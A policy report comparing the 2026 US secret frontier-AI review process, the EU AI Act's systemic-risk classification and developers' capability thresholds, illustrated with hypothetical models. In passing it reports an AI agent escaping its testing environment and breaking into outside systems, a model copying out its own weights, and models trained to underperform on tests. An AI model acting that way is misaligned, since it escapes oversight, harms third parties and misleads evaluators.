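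The order gives the NSA director the final decision, but it is unclear what the director decides. One sentence tells the departments to build the test, determine the threshold and share "such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate. The next gives "such a determination" to the director, who must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. On a literal reading, the director chooses the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* reads the order as letting the director make the final decision on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) says the director decides when to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the standard and applies it.

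If the literal reading is right, the order does not specify who judges individual models. It provides only that developers can engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies.

Under the order, officials share assessments only as they think appropriate, so developers may or may not learn the result, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

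Participation is voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the developer's trade secrets. It can also help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to repair their systems. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to hold back the American lead over China. According to Breaking Defense, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying their releases.

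The order would impose no penalty if Alder's company declined to take part. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. As is standard in executive orders, it also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could have gaps if major developers stay out, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

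### How voluntary the process is

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that the arrangement is only partly voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he says that a developer can decline to hand over access but "can't decline the label", which comes from a benchmark the developer can neither see nor contest.

Once a model is on public sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer, but before release the agency normally has nothing to test unless the developer cooperates. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director wanted access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part.

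The government can also give developers reasons to cooperate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the limited launch "bad news", and then cites a report that the administration had approved a broad one. The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

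Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence through this order, because that would have required an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. This limits what officials can formally require under the order, but it doesn't protect a company that gives in to avoid a fight. The events of June are fairly strong evidence that a developer would now hesitate to refuse a request, but poor evidence about the NSA's threshold, because both happened before the August deadline and neither company's restrictions came with a published finding that its model was a covered frontier model.

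### What has become public since the August deadline

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, which sets out the voluntary process. It would not disclose the contents, even though the framework is not classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework.

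The next day officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has "state-of-the-art" abilities, and poses a "national security risk". The framework does not clearly define either quoted term.

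If this account is accurate, the framework differs from the order in three ways. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. "State-of-the-art" suggests a relative threshold, which the order does not mention. The framework also excludes models whose weights anyone can download, regardless of capability, so Alder could be covered only if its developer did not release the weights publicly.

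The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to justify by danger, since their safeguards are the easiest to remove. Biden's definition had no such exception. A practical argument for the exclusion is that a process based on cooperation can't do much about foreign developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. But that doesn't explain why officials would pass up the chance to examine an American open-weight model before its release, after which an examination can't change what happens to it.

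Axios also reported that officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review. The government would store models in high-security environments, restrict which employees can use them, and keep detailed logs. These measures partly address the Congressional Research Service's concern that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This reopens the question of whether to assess a model's weights or the finished product, because Trump's order does not mention safeguards. A late version is useful to testers because a model may gain abilities in the last weeks of training. But if its filters are on, a low score might only mean that the filters work. Reducing or removing safeguards before testing addresses this problem. NIST (2026) said in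 May 2026 that developers frequently give such models to its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The public does not know whether the NSA's process requires the same.

The campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. These were almost entirely redacted, but they confirmed that two senior White House technology officials were involved in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

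CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. The government has published no list of covered frontier models, and press coverage up to that date had not identified any, so the NSA may have designated several models or none.

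### Reasons for a secret threshold

Defenders of the classified test have two substantial arguments. A published test is easy to game, and here a company would be tempted to make its model score badly. If Alder's company knew which 50 practice networks the NSA used, it could train Alder to fail on those while keeping its general skill at break-ins. Alder would then avoid the label without becoming any safer. Even an honest company might spoil a published test by accident, since the tasks and solutions would spread online and end up in training data.

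Disclosing the details may also be dangerous. A realistic test of whether a model can break into computer systems could include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the threshold which attacks the NSA considers difficult to stop.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide which kinds of ability count, and they don't explain why the White House has withheld an unclassified document about procedure. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but wants the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the director's decision process made public. She compares the problem with encryption, where for decades export rules specified publicly the key lengths at which controls began, so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government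 kept its assessment methods secret.

The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer knows its product's key length from the design, while Alder's company would have to run a test to find out how capable Alder is, and its practice networks might be easier or harder than the NSA's. A published threshold of "25 out of 50" would mean little without the 50 networks. The government could reduce the problem by publishing sample tasks of similar difficulty and regularly replacing the secret ones. It could also use a rough public screen to tell developers that a review is likely, as De Mooy suggests, and leave the final decision to the classified test.

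Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. If the NSA gave Alder too few attempts, nobody outside the process could tell that its score was too low. CAISI might have provided a public comparison, but Senator Budd's office wrote in June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

The companies that have seen the framework can prepare for it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published. Open-weight models are apparently exempt, but a small company deciding whether to release its weights would need to know that and the terms of the exemption.

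### Appeals and independent assessors

The order gives a company no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has wrongly labelled its model. De Mooy argues that the company should receive the decision and a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to another government authority. She also argues that when the time for a review runs out, the model should be released by default unless officials invoke a specific legal power to continue the restriction. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants Congress to provide for disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. It accepts that the president may need a temporary power to impose such restrictions.

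The lack of an appeal matters most if the label decides in practice when a company can sell its main product. A mistake could then cost a fortune, and most regulated industries would expect a hearing. If the label only leads to an invitation that the company can decline, a mistake is just a nuisance. The government can't easily justify the lack of appeals by calling the programme voluntary while also using export controls to make refusal dangerous.

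Appeals would not catch the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model tests below the threshold. Its company has no reason to complain, and members of the public who might complain don't know the result. Someone independent would have to check the tests.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, made a proposal of this kind in October 2026. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a security centre run by the MITRE Corporation, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have the secure buildings and technical staff that classified tests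 require.

Their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when federal agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessment. The Federation admits another step would take time and money, but thinks the existing contracts and facilities keep the cost manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies can't currently tell whether they are eligible for early access.

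This would probably improve the measurements, because a second team could notice that a test gave Alder too few attempts, or that its filters were still on, without revealing the tasks to anyone who lacks clearance. It would be less useful against political pressure, because the centres depend on the government for funding and already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. The proposal also gives developers no way to appeal. A foreign government would have to trust a classified result produced by one set of American institutions and checked by another.

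## The EU's general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has much of what the American process lacks, including a published threshold, a deadline for companies to report, a way to contest the result and a promised public list of the models covered. But the threshold is based on training compute, and the European Commission has not yet specified how to carry out the Act's other test, which is based on capability.

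### Two definitions that lean on each other

Article 3 of the Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

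The first definition, of high-impact capabilities, does not depend on danger. A model that matched the world's best at translation and mathematics could have such capabilities even if it were very bad at hacking. The second definition, of systemic risk, covers harm but builds on the first, so on a strict reading, a harm that much weaker models could also cause is not a systemic risk under the Act, however severe it is.

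The Commission does not take "high-impact" to mean a fixed level of ability and expects the level to rise as models improve.

### The two routes in Article 51

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also enters if the Commission decides, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

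The first route applies automatically once a model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider (the Act's word for the company that puts it on the market) then has the extra duties. To find out whether Alder qualified, its company would have to choose the benchmarks, pick the models to compare Alder with, and decide how close a score counts as a match, because Article 51 doesn't specify any of these. It leaves further benchmarks to delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act.

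In the meantime, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder is above this threshold, so its company can skip the benchmark questions unless it wants to dispute the presumption.

The compute threshold has largely replaced the capability test. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold or if it modifies a high-impact model heavily enough, unless a delegated act adds other triggers. A company that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model equal to the best in the world would therefore have nothing to report, even though Article 51 would immediately classify the model as having systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* seems to go further, because it requires notice of any model that meets the capability condition. The guidelines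 don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Notice and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Alder's company would therefore report before it started training Alder. Its notice would give the estimate to two significant figures, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the company calculated it.

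A company that expects its model to stay below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has to keep counting compute after the main training run, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and another 3 × 10²⁴ on later training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the threshold, perhaps months after it went on sale.

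With the notice, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines rule out the easiest version of the second argument, which is to cite safeguards the provider already has or plans to add. The American definition of 2023 also disregarded safeguards. In the EU, a provider can still use them afterwards to help meet its duty to reduce the risks.

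The burden of proof is on the provider. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

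A second hypothetical model, Birch, is a language model for all the EU's official languages, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It solves only 30% of the problems in a programming test, while the best models solve 85%. To get Birch out of the category, its provider would have to show that it is similarly far behind in other areas, such as science and long tasks with tools. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected tool use.

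The Commission wouldn't have to prove that Birch is strong. It could reject the company's arguments if they didn't "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it would take into account that Birch was trained with twice the threshold compute. It would also have reason to ask how hard the company had tried to get good results, since the company would gain from low scores.

The argument is harder to make because the company sends it with the notice, which may be due before training starts. The company might then have to rely on forecasts, and few companies forecast weak performance for a model they plan to train. But Birch's case gets stronger as its rivals improve, because 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes weaker evidence that its model is among the most advanced.

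### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the relevant facts and a justification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to send a required notice. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

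Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must take into account when it designates a model as equivalent to the most advanced models. The criteria below follow the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the annex doesn't sort the criteria.

| Criterion | What it mainly measures |
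|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Input |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Input |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | Input |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Partly input, partly capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Capability |
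| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

Only one of the annex's seven criteria is mainly about capability, and none mentions weapons, hacking or any other dangerous skill. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, and a recital calls for an "overall assessment", which gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

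The two criteria on reach fit the definitions badly. A mediocre chatbot with 50 million users might have an "impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, and Article 51 seems to let the Commission designate it on that basis. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which the chatbot lacks, and its provider would surely contest the designation on that ground.

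### A small model with one dangerous skill

Suppose a company trains a model called Cedar with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, first on general text and then on virology papers and laboratory protocols. Cedar writes passable letters and average code, but it is better than any other model at finding errors in a plan for growing a virus. It has 300 business customers. The company does not have to notify the Commission about Cedar.

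To designate Cedar, the Commission would first have to establish that it is a general-purpose model. The guidelines' rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Cedar passes this test, but its company could still object that it does only a narrow set of tasks well, because the guidelines exclude a model that passes the test but can only transcribe speech. A model that produced only protein sequences would probably not count as general-purpose, even if those proteins were dangerous.

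The harder question is whether Cedar's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The company would say that Cedar trails them on almost every benchmark and has few customers. The Commission would answer that Cedar beats them at virology, that Annex XIII refers to evaluations and biological sequences, and that public health is one of the interests the Act protects.

The Act doesn't settle whether one outstanding skill is enough to put a model in the category. Under one recital, thresholds and benchmarks should predict a model's generality as well as its risk, which favours the company. The purpose of the category favours the Commission, since it would be strange to protect public health from the strongest all-round models but not from the model most capable in virology. The Commission's case seems respectable, but it would have to rest on good tests of Cedar, because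 the input and reach criteria weigh against designation.

The Commission would also have to find out about Cedar, perhaps from the scientific panel, an employee or a business that builds on the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, opened channels for whistleblowers and for such businesses in 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

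If the Commission designated Cedar, the duties would start when it informed the company. Six months later, the company could ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. If rivals had released much better virology models, that might be such a reason, because Cedar is compared with the most advanced models. If the Commission kept the designation, the company could ask again after another six months.

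### How the guidelines count compute

Most cases depend on the compute total. Providers should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company uses another model to generate 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the answers are publicly accessible. If it builds its model from existing weights, it must add the compute used to produce those weights.

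When providers count a model's training compute, they can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of "parent" models used in distillation. The last exclusion matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company trains a parent with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ to generate private answers from it, and trains a smaller model on them with 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, even if it has inherited much of the parent's hacking skill. The parent's training compute would have counted if the company had started from a copy of the parent's weights.

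Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is above the 10²⁵ threshold. The margin is reasonable for forecasts made before training, and few models will fall inside it, but it makes even this supposedly countable threshold imprecise.

### Modified models

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

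A third of Alder's original training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company modifying Alder can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that meets the test takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission.

The European Commission admits that few modifications may currently be this large. Someone who strips out Alder's refusals and trains it on a few thousand successful attacks would use a tiny fraction of that compute, so they would not normally become a provider. The American definition of 2023 covered models that people could "easily" modify to become dangerous. In the EU, the company that originally made Alder seems to be responsible for addressing this risk. The guidelines justify the one-third rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects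 of very large modifications, which implies that it should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment.

### What designation brings

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk do not get these exemptions. They must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The AI Office counts it as a reportable incident if someone steals a model's weights or if the model copies them out itself.

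In its press release of July 2026, the European Commission lists the large-scale harms that providers of these models must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the EU, a model usually enters the category because of its compute and its provider must then test it for dangerous skills, whereas officials in the American process of 2026 use such tests to decide whether a model belongs in the category.

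The code of practice details those tests and also covers who is responsible inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires providers to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

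Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to it, and may reduce a fine if they do. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the law, and can expect more questions. Signing doesn't affect whether a model is classed as having systemic risk, and a provider whose models fall below the threshold may also sign up to the commitments.

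The code's drafters assumed that its chapter on advanced models would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. They warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models but might soon stop working. A chapter written for the world's richest laboratories could be a heavy burden on Birch's company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

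The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) came into force eight days later and sets rules on how providers must give access and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

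The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the classification rules. The Commission's consolidated texts of Articles 51 and 52 show no changes from it, and the threshold is still 10²⁵. The amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on purpose, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. They also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

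The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office must therefore have a working idea of which providers those are.

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more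 information, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

The incidents have exposed a dispute about when the Act begins to apply to a model. Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and lawyers told the press that the AI Office therefore has no authority over testing. The Commission's guidelines support the opposite view, since they count a model's life from the start of its main training run and call for risk assessment throughout. The early notice requirement also supports the Commission, because it would be odd to make companies report a model before training if the Act did not cover the model until its release. Still, the exclusion is in the Act itself, and the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of it.

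### What the public record contains

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list was publicly available by early December 2026. There is no public figure for how many notices the Commission has received, and no public record of it designating a model below the compute threshold.

No provider is widely known to have made a successful rebuttal. One could have done so without the public learning of it, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals.

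The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That law covers large online services and is separate from the AI Act, so the designation does not affect whether the model behind ChatGPT poses a systemic risk.

Outsiders can therefore read the EU's rule but can't see which models it covers. A foreign government that wanted to know whether the EU had placed a particular model in the category would have to ask the Commission or trust the provider. Even the Commission depends heavily on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The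 signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would require staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Whether the capability route is empty

Critics can make a strong case that the EU designates models by compute but describes the criterion as capability. Nobody has specified the benchmarks that Article 51 refers to. A high score doesn't trigger a notice, and no model is publicly known to have entered the category because of its capabilities.

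The European Commission replies that 10²⁵ FLOP was only a starting point. In its published answers to common questions, it notes that it can adjust the threshold, add others and designate further models by criteria that include evaluations. A recital in the Act likewise calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" that the Commission should supplement with benchmarks, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary.

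The Commission's Joint Research Centre has set up a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in the category, and has published six reports with significant implications for how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists advice on classification and evaluation methods among the scientific panel's core tasks. But an internal document from early 2026 included the criteria for designating models among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

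The delay is easier to defend for large models than for small ones. The biggest developers' models were probably trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a benchmark would rarely change their status, and the duty to test for dangerous skills already applies to them. A new office with few staff could reasonably deal with those companies first. If the threshold covers too many weak models, their providers can at least try to rebut the presumption.

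Cedar's case has no such remedy. Its company has no reason to come forward, the public has no benchmark to hold it to, and the Commission would have to build a case from criteria it has put off clarifying. The same is true of a small model distilled from a dangerous one, and such models should become more common as companies learn to do more with less compute. The Commission can designate these models, but providers currently have no official test for whether a small model is capable enough to be designated.

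## The capability thresholds developers set for themselves

Several AI developers have published thresholds for how capable a model must be before extra duties begin, a step the European Commission has put off. They test models against these thresholds and announce some of the results. The best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

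The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its policy, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 it described that version as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind introduced version 3.1 of its policy on 17 April 2026. Each company wrote its own thresholds, although some laws now refer to such policies.

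### From a threat scenario to a decision

OpenAI describes the steps most fully. Its staff start with a way a model could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks the underlying capability if the threat is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. It currently tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

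OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of dangerous capability it tracks. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route.

Testers then run automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can order deeper work such as laboratory studies. The group uses "holistic judgment" to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

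Suppose OpenAI had trained Alder, and it passed the indicative score on three of four cyber tests. The group could designate it High, decide that the three tests were too easy, or ask for more evidence. If the group chose High, OpenAI would need strong security while developing Alder and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If it chose Critical, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release.

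Anthropic relies even less on scores fixed in advance. In October 2024 it stopped using prespecified tests to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, saying that its best tests changed too often and that predefined ones might miss new risks. Staff now set out their arguments in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another oversight body.

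Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and protective measures when a risk is significant but the model is still below the critical level.

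### The wording side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds. Google's column lists the critical levels from version 3.0, published in September 2025. Version 3.1 mainly added the tracked levels and a higher security standard.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
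| Biology, higher level | Lets a well-funded team design and use a novel weapon without one of the few hundred top specialists it would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help | No higher level |
| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
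| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI at comparable cost |

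These policies use similar terms, such as "critical," for different levels of capability. Google's critical level for biology concerns actors with modest resources, which puts it closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only when it crosses the threshold for automated research, which is far above OpenAI's High. Two companies' models could therefore both be "below critical" and still differ greatly in capability.

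The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with nothing better than 2023's AI models. Help that a chatbot could already give in 2023 would therefore count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

A model could easily cross one company's threshold but not another's. Alder's skill at break-ins could make it High or Critical at OpenAI, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anthropic does act on such skills, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but outsiders can't predict from its scaling policy when it will.

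OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds also differ in scope. A model that helps an experienced virologist design a dangerous new virus, but can't help produce or spread it, might reach OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns developing the threat. Anthropic's higher threshold covers the whole path from design to dissemination, for weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19.

Anthropic and OpenAI set conflicting numerical thresholds for automated research. If a generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024 and AI tools cut that to 7 weeks for most of a year, progress would be almost three times as fast. That would probably meet Anthropic's threshold of doubling, if the company also expected the acceleration to continue. OpenAI's threshold would require cutting the time to 4 weeks, so the model behind the tools would not be Critical unless it counted as a superhuman research scientist.

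Elsewhere the thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "many". Two careful teams could read the same test results and disagree about whether a novice had received meaningful help. Governments that used one of these definitions in an agreement would face the same disagreement and have to decide whose judgement settled it.

### Designating a model as a precaution

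Evidence often does not show clearly whether a powerful model has crossed a capability threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect in May 2025, allowed the company to keep ordinary protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to apply stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the model knew more about these weapons than earlier models did, and Anthropic could no longer rule the ability out. As a precaution, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which tightened security for the model's weights and added filters to block dangerous requests about these weapons.

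OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. In August 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google added protections while it continued to study whether the model had reached the critical level.

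A precautionary rule covers a model unless the company can show that it is below the threshold. If testers think there is a 30% chance that Alder is over the threshold, a precautionary rule covers it, but a rule that requires proof of danger does not. Precaution makes sense when a missed weapon-making ability could kill thousands of people and a false alarm mostly means that filters inconvenience some biologists. It also gives the company less reason to run weak tests, since an inconclusive result no longer exempts the model.

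The drawback is that a designation then reveals less about the model, since "High" may mean that OpenAI has shown the model has an ability or only suspects it does. Two governments could adopt identical thresholds and still designate different models if one required proof and the other did not.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

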